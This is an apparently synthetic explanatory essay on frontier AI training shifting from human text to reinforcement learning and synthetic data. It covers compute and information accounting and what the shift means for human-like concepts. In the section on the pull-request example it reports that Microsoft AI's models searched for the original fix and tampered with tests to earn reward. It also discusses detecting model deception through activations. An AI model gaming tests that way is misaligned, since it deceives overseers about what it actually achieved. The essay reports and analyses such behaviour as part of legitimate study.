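# The shift of frontier AI training from human text toward reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and what it means for human-like concepts

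## How a frontier model is trained, and the claim about human concepts

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, in several stages. Until 2024, almost all the computation went into the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text that people wrote. Developers now put much of the computation into reinforcement learning (RL), where the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure determines which attempts become more likely. They also train on text that other models wrote. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimates that text prediction fell from 67% to 7% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computation between early 2024 and late 2026 (figures reproduced in Lambert, 2026, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*).

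Today's models also seem to sort the world much as people do. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI developer Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) write that human concepts appear to be "the native language in which AI assistants operate". One explanation is that models think in categories people can recognise partly because they learned from human text. If so, training future models on less human text could make their categories harder for people to recognise.

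The worry combines an explanation, that models have human-like concepts because they train on human text, with a forecast, that they will lose those concepts as the human share of training falls. The forecast could be wrong even if the explanation is right, because a developer who adds a long run of RL after trillions of tokens of human text lowers the human share without removing any of that text. The explanation could also be wrong. The world may fall into kinds that any capable learner would find, in which case other data would have taught models the same concepts.

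### The stages of training

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), an unusually detailed technical report, describes a model of the same name with a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens. Training a model means adjusting the numbers inside its network, which are called parameters. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses roughly 35 billion of them to process each token. Researchers measure the computation used in training in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication.

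Pretraining is the first stage and the one that consumes the most text. Its objective, in the notation of *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), is to maximise

$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{PT}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x$ for a document from the training corpus $\mathcal{D}_{\text{PT}}$, and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. In words: given everything up to some point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that actually came next.

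Microsoft AI pretrained its model on 30 trillion tokens from web pages, books, papers and public code. It left out synthetic data, meaning text produced by a model or a program, and tried to filter out AI-written pages. Code made up 54.6% of the tokens in this "human text", general web text 14.9%, and books and journals 3.1%. If training on this corpus leads a model toward human concepts, much of that influence comes from what programmers wrote.

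Mid-training keeps the same learning signal but changes the mix of data. Microsoft AI used a further 3.55 trillion tokens from the better parts of the same corpus, raising science and mathematics to 35% and keeping code at 55%. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose data and training code are all public. Their 100 billion tokens of mid-training were partly meant to prepare them for later training, so the mix deliberately included instructions and "thinking traces", which are written-out reasoning that precedes an answer. Mid-training seems to provide gains that RL cannot easily replace. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power* summarises more than 500 controlled experiments in which mid-training improved reasoning three- to fourfold, while models trained on the same mathematics and science only through RL improved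 little.

Everything after that is post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The model is given a prompt and a desired response and learns to predict the response token by token, as in pretraining. The source of these responses has changed over the years. People wrote them for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, as Lambert recounts. The Olmo 3 team used synthetic examples with long thinking traces. Microsoft AI gathered about a million successful reasoning traces from its own model's RL runs and fine-tuned on those. So although supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples, very little of what it imitates may be human writing.

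Many developers then tune the model to preferences. For InstructGPT, people compared pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learned to predict their choices, and RL pushed the language model toward answers the reward model scored highly. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on post-training, Verma (2026) writes that fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RL scored by a program teaches judgment.

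The recent growth has been in that last kind of RL. The program supplies a verifiable reward, a score that comes from a check such as a unit test or a known answer. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the appeal is that every one of Mellum 2's training prompts allowed an unambiguous check, so the developers never had to train a reward model whose errors might swamp the signal. Pretraining and fine-tuning both approximate a fixed external dataset, whereas in RL, as *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) points out, the model learns from its own output.

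The mechanics are simple enough to follow by hand. For each problem the model generates a group of rollouts, each a complete attempt. Microsoft AI used groups of 128. Rollout $i$ receives a reward $R_i$, and the training procedure converts it into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_{1:128})}{\text{std}(R_{1:128})}$$

which measures how much better the attempt did than its siblings. Suppose 32 of the 128 pass and the reward is simply 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Every token in a passing rollout then becomes somewhat more likely and every token in a failing one somewhat less. Microsoft AI discarded problems whose pass rate fell outside 10% to 80%, because a group that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails offers little to compare.

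Recipes in 2026 often add a further step. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trains separate expert models for areas such as mathematics and coding, each with fine-tuning and then RL. It then merges them by on-policy distillation (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), in which a single student model generates text and training moves its probabilities toward those of the expert teachers. In that step, the student learns directly from the output of other models, which were themselves trained by both imitation and reward.

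### One bug, two learning signals

Suppose a function in a code repository splits search results into pages but drops the last result on each page. A user reports the bug. A programmer replaces `items[start:end-1]` with `items[start:end]`, adds a unit test that failed before the change and passes after it, and submits both as a pull request, a proposed change for other contributors to review.

Microsoft AI includes pull requests in its pretraining text, so this pull request may be among a model's training data. After `items[start:`, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the programmer's choice was `end`. If the model gave `end` a probability of 10%, its penalty at that token is 2.3 (the negative natural logarithm of 0.1); at 90% the penalty would have been about 0.1. The model may have favoured `start+size`, which repairs the fault equally well, but the objective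 gives no credit for that. The model is also trained to predict the programmer's comment, the name of the test and the apology in the description, since those are tokens too. Representing how programmers think about bugs and explain them to one another helps it predict these tokens well, and this is how human text is supposed to teach human categories.

The same pull request can also become an RL task. Microsoft AI started from 102 million public pull requests and ended with 265,617 working tasks from 94,044 repositories. In each task, the model gets the repository as it stood before the fix, a description of the problem, a command line and a file editor. It reads and edits files and runs commands until it stops or reaches a limit. A grader then runs tests that were hidden during the attempt. To succeed, the model must make the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already passed.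 The programmer's own patch is used only to check the grader beforehand, by confirming that an empty change fails and the patch passes.

Here `start+size` gets the same reward as `end`. So would a contorted rewrite of the whole function that no programmer would have submitted, provided the tests pass. In a Microsoft AI production run that Lambert charts, software engineering attempts had a median length of 93 minutes and 249 turns. The score for an attempt applies equally to every token the model wrote, including reasoning for which no person supplied an example answer. Any attempt that passes is rewarded, however it does so. Microsoft AI caught its models searching the internet for the original fix, looking for it in the repository's history and tampering with the tests, and had to block each of these methods.

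The contrast is easy to exaggerate, because people still shape reinforcement learning. They wrote the repository, the bug report and usually the tests. Developers also add rewards unrelated to passing the tests. Microsoft AI, for example, added a reward for reasoning in English after finding that words from other languages crept into long reasoning traces and destabilised training. Most importantly, the first rollouts come from a model already trained on an enormous amount of human code, so the attempts that can be rewarded initially resemble what people do.

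How far RL then moves a model from that starting point is disputed. Verma, working with one or a few processors at a time, concludes that RL sharpens a model's existing abilities but does not expand them. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* found that the effect depended on the training that preceded RL. The researchers pretrained a one-billion-parameter model and gave it grade-school math questions. When they fine-tuned the model on the same questions before RL, RL raised the success rate on a single try but slightly lowered the chance that at least one of 32 tries would succeed. When RL came straight after pretraining, both figures rose, which suggests that the model was finding solutions it had rarely or never produced before. Both studies were far below the scale of a frontier run, and neither measured concepts.

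### What a human-like concept is

While a model processes text, it stores its intermediate results as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a venue for Anthropic's work on model internals, point out that these numbers are opaque to a human reader. A concept inside a model is a category that the numbers encode, a pattern that recurs across inputs with something in common and affects what the model does next. The concept is human-like to the extent that it groups things roughly as people do.

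*Some thoughts on human abstractions*, a forum post on AI alignment, uses the example of "tree". People have some procedure, mostly unspoken, for deciding whether a thing is a tree. Learning that procedure helps a model predict human writing, because it governs where the word appears. Learning what is "actually" a tree doesn't help where the two differ. A banana plant is botanically a giant herb with no woody trunk, but people often call it a tree, so a model that predicts their sentences well will place it near the palms. A system rewarded only for estimating timber yields would gain nothing by grouping it with palms, so its category might be sound and still differ from ours.

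Odd categories do turn up in existing models. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt and colleagues froze a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B, and trained a single new word on a set of terse answers. They then asked the model for synonyms of the new word. One of its suggestions was "lack", which looked like an error. But when they asked for "a lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe, the model replied with a handful of clipped words, closer in tone to the training examples than its reply when asked for a single sentence. Asking for "a lack answer" also worked to some extent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model. Hewitt and colleagues call such terms machine-only synonyms. This is one anecdote about one word, but it is a warning that a model can write fluent English and still group English words in ways no English speaker would. Human-likeness is a matter of degree,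 and today's models are not fully human-like.

### Why recognisable categories matter

People who inspect a model's internals rely on the model having human-like concepts. To check whether a model is being deceptive, an auditor usually collects examples of deception, finds the activation pattern they share, and watches for that pattern while the model works. This method succeeds only if the model represents its own deception in much the same way as the deception in the examples. Marks and colleagues describe the fear that a deceiving model's internal states might "bear no resemblance to human concepts of deception".

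They are fairly optimistic for now. Tools that break activations into separate features, when fitted to a model just after pretraining, typically still work on the same model after post-training, so the features seem to survive. But they caution that features inherited from pretraining may be the easiest to interpret, in which case researchers would find mostly those.

Others want to learn from models as well as oversee them. They face the same obstacle, because a person can't adopt a model's way of dividing up a problem without some grasp of the categories it uses. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that existing human vocabulary will be enough, and propose coining words for machine concepts, as they did in the tiramisu experiment.

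The effect of heavy RL on the concepts a model starts with is disputed. Marks and colleagues argue that training tends to adapt existing machinery rather than build new machinery, which would preserve the concepts learned in pretraining. They also expect a massive increase in post-training to make models less similar to their pretrained starting points. The forum post *how does reinforcement learning affect models* (2026) goes further, arguing that weak RL may do little more than choose among the human-like characters a model has already learned to imitate, while strong RL favours whatever strategy earns reward, human-like or not. Its main evidence is that a model's written reasoning can become harder for people to read under enough RL pressure. But this evidence concerns only the model's output, and a model that writes oddly could still be using ordinary concepts.

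This debate tends to mix three questions. The first is how large the shift is, and the answer depends on whether one counts FLOPs, tokens or something else. The second is whether training on model-made data makes models less accurate or less varied. The best-known danger is model collapse, the decay that can set in when each generation of models trains on the previous one's output. The third is whether RL or synthetic data changes a model's concepts. A model could train mostly by RL and keep the categories it learned from human text, or train on synthetic data and stay accurate while its categories drifted. Only measuring the concepts themselves would distinguish these cases.

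## How to compare reinforcement-learning compute with pretraining compute

The size of the shift toward RL depends on the unit of measurement. The usual unit is the FLOP, because FLOPs can be roughly estimated from just the model's size and the number of tokens it processed.

### Counting the arithmetic

To process one token, a network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter it uses. A model with $N$ active parameters, meaning those it uses for a given token, therefore spends about $2N$ FLOPs per token. Learning from the token costs about $4N$ more, since the training procedure has to work backwards through the network and calculate how each parameter should change. For $D$ tokens, pretraining costs

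$$C_{\text{pretraining}} \approx 6ND$$

RL adds the cost of writing the text. To see where the computation goes, it helps to follow one step of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares attempts in groups, as Microsoft AI does. DeepSeek used it for R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to RL, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the settings:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, 512 in all. Each can run to 32,768 tokens, a limit DeepSeek doubled late in training.
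2. A program scores each attempt for a correct answer and for the required format.
3. The procedure turns each group's scores into advantages, $A_i$.
4. An update adjusts the model's probabilities accordingly.

For a question $q$ with attempts $o_1, \dots, o_G$, the update tries to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

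Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the slightly older version that generated the attempts. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and spread them over 16 updates, so the two versions increasingly differed as the updates proceeded. The ratio $\rho_i$ corrects for this difference, and clipping it keeps any one batch from changing the model too much. The last term penalizes divergence from a frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

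Writing the attempts costs $2N$ per token and the update costs $6N$. If a reference model also has to process the attempts, that adds another $2N$. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, use this accounting for small language models that play chess. For $T$ rollout tokens, prompts included,

$$C_{\text{RL}} \approx 8NT \quad \text{or, with a reference model,} \quad 10NT$$

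Under the $8N$ rule, generating attempts takes a quarter of the arithmetic and training on them takes three-quarters. Scoring the attempts and comparing each with its group take almost no compute, at least when the score comes from a simple check.

### What the rules leave out

Both rules cover only the arithmetic that involves the model's parameters. A model also has to relate each new token to the earlier ones, through a mechanism called attention, and that work grows with the length of the text. The omission flatters RL, because its attempts are often very long, while DeepSeek began pretraining its V4 models on sequences of only about 4,000 tokens. At extreme lengths the error is large. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, with a million tokens of context V4-Pro needs 27% as many FLOPs per token as the earlier V3.2. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so it must need at least 98 billion FLOPs.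 V3.2 must then have needed at least 360 billion, or about five times what the $2N$ rule gives for its 37 billion active parameters. (DeepSeek counts in 8-bit-equivalent operations, so the multiple is approximate.)

Developers also spend compute generating attempts that the model never learns from. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that a group in which every attempt gets the same score uses its full generation budget but gives the model nothing to learn from. This happens often on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all the attempts in a group of 16 will fail 44% of the time. If half of all generated tokens are discarded, each token used in the update takes $10N$ FLOPs instead of $8N$, not counting any reference model. Each extra training pass over a batch adds another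 $6N$ per token, though DeepSeek made only one pass for R1-Zero.

For tasks without a simple check, DeepSeek uses the V4 model itself as the judge, which adds $2N$ FLOPs for every token the judge reads or writes. Tools and tests add time and money but no model FLOPs. Most of the environments in which agents practise run on CPU servers (Patel and AJ, 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*). In a single cluster, DeepSeek manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes, which are isolated machines where agents can run commands.

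People can also disagree about which training stages count as RL. In its V4 recipe, DeepSeek replaced a final stage of mixed RL with on-policy distillation from more than ten teacher models. The student uses $2N$ FLOPs per token to generate attempts and $6N$ to train on them, and a teacher of the same size uses $2N$ to assess them. This is the same compute per token as GRPO with a reference model, but there is no reward. The RL share reported for a training run therefore depends on whether this stage is counted as RL or as imitation.

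### When RL would match pretraining

DeepSeek-V4-Pro makes a convenient example because DeepSeek published both numbers that the pretraining rule needs. With 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, pretraining cost about

$$6 \times (49 \times 10^{9}) \times (33 \times 10^{12}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOPs}$$

At $8N$, each rollout token takes $3.9 \times 10^{11}$ FLOPs, so RL would match pretraining compute after about 25 trillion rollout tokens. Model size cancels out, so under the $8N$ rule any model reaches parity when it has used three-quarters as many rollout tokens as pretraining tokens.

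If the average attempt is 50,000 tokens long, 25 trillion tokens make about 495 million attempts. That length is an assumption. If attempts average a million tokens, which is plausible for long agent tasks, the same total makes only 25 million. Both numbers are large by the standards of early 2025. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts, or 5.3 million attempts, which is about 1% of 495 million.

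Running that many attempts also requires a large supply of problems. Microsoft AI's 265,617 software tasks, with 128 attempts at each, would yield 34 million attempts per pass. A developer with only those tasks would have to go through them about 15 times to reach 495 million. By then the model would probably solve many of the tasks nearly every time and have little left to learn from those.

### Why parity in GPU-hours comes sooner

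Developers rent or buy hardware by the processor, and a FLOP spent generating text takes far more processor time than one spent training on it. Gholipour and colleagues found that generation took 49% of the time in an RL step for fairly short responses and 58% for longer ones. The measurements they collected from other teams range from about 70% to over 90%. An estimate based on the $8N$ rule would put generation's share at 25%.

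Much of the gap comes from memory. In pretraining, a graphics processor (GPU) can work on thousands of positions at once because the text already exists. During generation, each token depends on the one before it, so for every new token the GPU has to fetch the model's parameters and stored results for the text so far from memory. This traffic leaves the GPU's arithmetic units idle much of the time, and *SortedRL* (2026) identifies it as the main limit on speed.

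A few very long attempts also waste hardware time. *EfficientRollout* (2026) charts one step for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in which half of the attempts finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took about 123. If the update has to wait for all of them, the hardware spends three-quarters of the generation time on the final 1%. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) found that about half of all GPU time was wasted in this way on one workload. It also found that doubling the GPUs for generation made training only 1.2 to 1.3 times faster.

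Suppose generation takes 70% of RL time and the update takes the other 30%, running as efficiently as pretraining. A rollout token would then take $1/0.3$, or 3.3, times as much GPU time as a pretraining token, but only 1.33 times as many FLOPs. V4-Pro's RL would match its pretraining in GPU-hours after about 10 trillion rollout tokens, whereas matching it in FLOPs would take 25 trillion. At 10 trillion tokens, RL would account for only 29% of the total FLOPs.

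RL spending should catch up with pretraining spending early for the same reason, and it also covers the sandboxes and the people who write hard problems. Some practices delay this by lowering RL's costs. Patel and AJ report that at least one lab generates training data on customer-serving hardware that would otherwise be idle outside peak hours, which makes that computation nearly free. DeepSeek generates its rollouts with parameters compressed to four bits, which reduces memory traffic.

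Another remedy is speculative decoding, in which a faster method guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks them together. In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026), it made whole RL steps 1.35 to 1.41 times faster without changing how accuracy developed. According to *NgramRL* (2026), the technique is harder to apply in RL than in ordinary use because training has already filled the GPU's memory and the model that the guesses must match changes with every update. Still, such speedups mean that a conversion rate between FLOPs and GPU-hours from one year may be badly wrong the next.

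### How much a reward can teach

Two training stages that use equal FLOPs may give a model very different amounts of information to learn from. The philosopher Toby Ord argues this in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He measures the information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers.

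In pretraining, every token provides information. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most an untrained model could learn from it. Once the model has learned how common each token is, that maximum falls to about 11 bits. For most of pretraining, the context makes the next token fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits remain to be learned.

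A pass/fail reward brings news once per attempt. If the model passes with probability $p$, the result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits}$$

A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information, which happens when the pass rate is 50%. At a pass rate of 5% it provides 0.29 bits, and at one in a thousand, 0.01. Microsoft AI keeps problems with pass rates from 10% to 80%, which provide at least 0.47 bits per attempt. To get at most one bit, the model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, or a million tokens on a long agent task. Ord concludes that moving from pretraining to RL cuts the information available per unit of computation by a factor of between a thousand and a million.

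For V4-Pro at FLOP parity, 495 million attempts would deliver at most 495 million bits of reward, or about 62 megabytes. At 3 bits per token, pretraining would have delivered about 99 trillion bits, or about 200,000 times as much. The 3-bit figure is uncertain. As a check, Ord divides the storage in GPT-4's parameters by its training tokens and gets about 3 bits per token, but this shows only that the model had room for that much information. Even so, pretraining would have delivered about 67,000 times as many bits as reinforcement learning at 1 bit per token, and about 670,000 times as many at 10.

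Ord notes that these are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. RL had still plainly worked, and Ord's explanation is that the shortage of information limits the breadth of what a model learns more than the depth. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that developers didn't have in mind, whereas RL improves the skills they chose to train. On this view, more RL should mean fewer surprising new abilities outside those areas.

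### Getting more out of an attempt

One reply is that rewards can be denser, most obviously by giving partial credit. A score stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits of information, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few. *Why Code, Why Now* (2026) adds that engineers have to design such scores by hand for each domain, to supply structure that ordinary text prediction gets automatically.

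On-policy distillation can provide much more than one bit of information per attempt. At every token of the student's attempt, DeepSeek compares the student's probabilities for the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens with the teacher's. But distillation can only transfer what the teacher has already learned, and the teacher still got at most one bit per attempt from pass/fail rewards.

*RLP* (2025) describes a way to get a reward at every position of ordinary text. Before predicting the next token $x_t$, the model writes a short thought $c_t$. Its reward is

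$$r(c_t) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c_t) - \log \bar{p}_\phi(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

which measures how much better it predicts the token than a baseline model that doesn't stop to think. This is RL by any definition. Yet if the text is human, the reward depends on predicting what a person wrote. A growing RL share made up of training like this would say little about a shrinking human influence.

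Feedback can also come as text. When an agent runs a program and it crashes, the error message may identify the faulty line, which is far more than one bit of information. Gholipour and colleagues describe an agent's attempt as the model's actions alternating with observations like this one. Ord's count leaves these observations out because it covers only the reward. In standard GRPO, however, the model isn't trained to predict the error message. It learns to act well after reading one, and the final reward still determines whether those actions become more or less likely. The extra information therefore reaches the parameters only indirectly, and nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much does.

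### Few bits, well aimed

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) accepts the count but denies that it matters much. The essay points out a problem for Ord's argument, which is that RL often produces strong gains within as few as ten updates. That would be next to impossible in pretraining. With batches like R1-Zero's, ten updates would provide about 5,000 bits of reward. The essay's explanation is that those bits directly concern success at the task, which is what the developer wants. Most of what pretraining teaches, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose, is irrelevant to any given task and acts as noise that drowns out the useful part.

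Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that RL can improve a model substantially through a very small change. They froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion parameters, and added a tiny component that steers it. They trained only that component, on grade-school maths problems. With 13 trainable numbers (26 bytes), RL raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning reached only 83%. With 120 numbers, RL reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning 84%. RL training used three passes over 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, so the model received at most 90,000 bits of reward. In the 13-number run, the whole change to the model took up 208 bits.

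Their explanation resembles the essay's. A worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so a model that imitates it has to store the incidental details too. In RL, features that lead to success correlate with higher rewards, while irrelevant variation averages out over many attempts.

The experiment has limits. Under a second evaluation set-up in the same paper, the untrained model already scored 88.2% on these problems, so part of the jump from 76% may come from learning how to present an answer. The fine-tuned models also imitated solutions from a dataset, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that imitating the model's own output might give different results. Most importantly, 26 bytes are too few to teach arithmetic from scratch, and they were enough here because they adjusted a network that could already do most of the maths.

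The two sides are closer than they first appear. The 2026 essay agrees that RL provides few bits of information, and infers that it can succeed only where the desired behaviour is already a few bits away, which is why developers first use mid-training to bring the model close enough. Ord likewise expects RL to improve particular skills and leave the rest mostly unchanged. They mainly disagree about how much this restricts RL in practice. If developers can keep preparing models for more kinds of task, RL may start to look broad after thousands of applications, even though each one is narrow.

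### One training run, four RL shares

Here is the hypothetical V4-Pro run at FLOP parity, with attempts of 50,000 tokens, no reference model and generation taking 70% of RL time:

| Unit | Pretraining | RL | RL share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 50% |
| Tokens | 33 trillion | 25 trillion | 43% |
| GPU-hours (pretraining = 1) | 1 | 2.5 | 71% |
| Information (text prediction against reward) | about 99 trillion bits | under 0.5 billion bits | under 0.0005% |

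The first three shares are of the same order of magnitude, but the information share is smaller by a factor of about 100,000. The human-text share also depends on the measure. In this run, the pretraining corpus would make up 57% of the tokens and almost all of the measured information, although some of the corpus might be synthetic.

None of these units measures how much training changes a model's concepts. The bit count limits how much the reward can specify, so pass/fail scores alone seem unlikely to define a rich new set of categories. But each update also depends on the model's attempts, and most of the variation among them is irrelevant to the task. At R1-Zero's batch size, 495 million attempts would mean nearly a million updates. Over that many updates, a model's categories could drift in ways the reward did not determine.

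## What developers have disclosed about the shift, 2024 to 2026

Developers seldom publish enough to fill in such a table for a real model. They have mostly published single ratios, often with no unit, in launch presentations and on product pages. Analysts have estimated some of the missing figures.

Much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from increasing its pretraining about a millionfold, according to Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. That changed with o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024.

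### OpenAI's chart and DeepSeek's bill

OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, a few months later. During the livestreamed announcement, it showed a chart of both models' scores on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, against compute. The final version of o3 was plotted at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters didn't explain what the compute axis measured. The research group Epoch AI argued in 2025 that it almost certainly showed RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had ten thousand times less compute than o3 and still scored around 25%, which would be very unlikely if the axis included all of its training.

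The inference is sound, but a tenfold increase doesn't establish how much compute RL used relative to pretraining. If RL for o1 used 1% as much compute as pretraining its base model, then RL for o3 used 10%, but if RL for o1 used 10%, then RL for o3 already used as much as pretraining.

DeepSeek's R1 paper lists 147,000 GPU-hours: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 itself and 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data. At $2 an hour, that comes to $294,000. Epoch AI puts the cost of the base model, DeepSeek-V3, at around $6 million at the same hourly price, so the reasoning training added about 5%.

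Epoch AI used a much higher estimate for R1's RL of 6 × 10²³ FLOPs, or 20% of V3's pretraining compute, with about 2 trillion generated tokens. This is too high given DeepSeek's own settings. R1-Zero's training comprised 5.3 million attempts, each limited to at most 65,536 tokens. If every attempt had reached that limit, they would have totaled about 350 billion tokens. At $10N$ FLOPs per token, this is about 4% of V3's pretraining compute, and the true figure must be lower because the limit was half as long for most of the run.

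The cost is also consistent with a January 2025 remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which Epoch AI quotes. Amodei wrote that spending on RL was "small for all players" and that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains.

RL took a far smaller share of training compute in some reasoning models. Nvidia used 140,000 GPU-hours of RL on Llama-Nemotron Ultra, nearly as many as DeepSeek's total, but it started from a Llama model that had taken about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to pretrain. Epoch AI estimates that the RL used less than 1% as much compute as the pretraining. Nemotron still scored about as well as R1 and o1. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI puts RL below 0.01% of pretraining compute, based on 90 training steps and about 460 million generated tokens.

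Before RL, Nvidia fine-tuned its model on data generated by R1, and Microsoft used data from OpenAI's o3-mini. R1 and o3-mini had also been trained with RL. A model can therefore get much of its behaviour from another company's RL, even when RL is a tiny share of its own training.

### Parity at xAI, a tenth at DeepSeek

When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run RL at the scale of pretraining. The company didn't say whether it meant FLOPs, GPU-hours or spending, which can differ widely. In the V4-Pro example, RL took as many GPU-hours as pretraining but accounted for only 29% of the FLOPs. xAI gave no token count, so its claim deserves less weight than DeepSeek's figures, but it shows that a leading developer was willing to describe RL as comparable in scale to pretraining less than a year after o1.

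DeepSeek moved more slowly. Late in the year, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported a post-training budget "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost". If that refers to V3's original $6 million, post-training cost more than $600,000, at least twice R1's cost.

That figure covers more than RL on the final model. DeepSeek first trained specialists in six domains, including mathematics, programming and agentic search, each with large-scale RL. The specialists then generated training data for the final model, which went through thousands more RL steps. DeepSeek also continued pretraining on 944 billion tokens, mainly to adapt the model to a form of attention that needs less compute. By the $6N$ rule, this continued pretraining used about 6% as much compute as V3's pretraining, more than half the stated minimum for post-training.

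DeepSeek said open models were weak on hard tasks partly because they received too little post-training compute, and it presented the larger budget as a remedy. This explanation suggests that DeepSeek thought its closed competitors were spending proportionally more.

Analysts' estimates for the same period vary widely by company. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, wrote in January 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team was using around 5% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. They thought the figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was likely under 5% at launch, and that Google had raised it for Gemini 3 but was still doing little post-training compared with other laboratories. At the other extreme, they reported that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. Kourabi and Patel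 follow the industry closely, but they don't show how they reached these percentages.

### Composer, the highest published share

The highest published ratios of post-training to pretraining compute come from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools. Early in 2026 it said that post-training Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining its base model, but it didn't publish the two amounts.

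Cursor's product page, *Composer*, reports that 85% of the compute for the later Composer 2.5 went into "additional training and RL". The other 15% went into the base model, Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained and released. Cursor therefore used about 5.7 times as much compute on the model as Moonshot had.

Composer is a poor guide to frontier models in general because it is built almost entirely for software engineering and because Cursor started with a free, already trained base model. Cursor could therefore use all its compute for later stages, which a developer building a general-purpose model from scratch can't do. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. RL could account for a smaller share of that model's compute simply because the total will include pretraining.

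The 85% also includes training other than RL. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained the previous version from the same base. Cursor first continued pretraining on mostly code, with most of the compute going to sequences of 32,000 tokens. It then extended the sequences to 256,000 tokens in a shorter phase and briefly fine-tuned the model on coding tasks before starting large-scale RL. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* confirms that the newer model also had continued pretraining.

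Without a breakdown, we can only calculate RL's share for assumed splits. If continued pretraining took a quarter of Cursor's own compute, RL would account for 64% of the total. If it took half, RL would account for about 43%, nearly three times the compute Moonshot used for the base model. RL probably used more compute than the original pretraining, but part of Cursor's 85% went to the same kind of training that Moonshot had done, on a narrower selection of text.

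Although RL made up a large share of Composer 2.5's training, it still drew on human work and feedback. Cursor made 25 times as many synthetic tasks for Composer 2.5 as for Composer 2, because the model had begun to solve most of its training problems. Many of these tasks start from real codebases. In one method, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to rebuild it so that the existing tests pass. Cursor also rewards coding style and clear communication, and uses the reactions of real users as a reward signal.

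Composer found solutions that its trainers hadn't foreseen. In one case, it recovered a deleted function's signature by finding a leftover type-checker cache and working out the file's format. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface.

Composer 2 also bears on the dispute over whether RL only sharpens what a model can already do. Cursor found that RL raised both the average score and the best score among several attempts on held-out coding tasks, which suggests that it does more than sharpen. The model has about a trillion parameters, far more than the models used in experiments on either side of the dispute, but the evidence comes from its developer and covers only coding.

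### The flagship models of 2026

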